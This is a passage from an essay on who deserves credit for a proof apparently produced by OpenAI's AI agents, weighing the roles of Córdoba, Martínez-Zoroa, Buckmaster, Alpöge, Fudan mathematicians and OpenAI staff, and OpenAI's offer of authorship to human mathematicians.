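Supporters of human-only credit could argue for crediting several groups of people. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story, and Gamburd (2026) writes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the machine assembled OpenAI's strategy "from a human program". The two mathematicians deserve much credit for that program. But they had not proved the theorem, and Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to prove it themselves.

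Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth for the Euler equations before OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, organized the agents and spent what Bubeck estimates was several million dollars on computing. The mathematicians at Fudan simplified the proof. Each group can claim some of the credit, but none found the proof that OpenAI published on September 8.

OpenAI offered to give humans the credit. According to TNW, Bubeck wrote to Alpöge that "all the academic accolades" for the result would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI later suggested that Buckmaster be the lead author of a rewritten version of its proof. Both sides agree that Buckmaster declined, but they disagree about how OpenAI proposed to treat Alpöge.

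If he had accepted, the paper would have had a human author, as the ACM and the *Leiden Declaration* call for. He could have earned authorship by explaining the proof. But readers who also credited him with finding it would have been wrong, since he had not seen it when he received the offer. A rule that only humans can get credit excludes the agents, but it does not determine which of Buckmaster, Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and OpenAI's staff should get credit, since they are all human.
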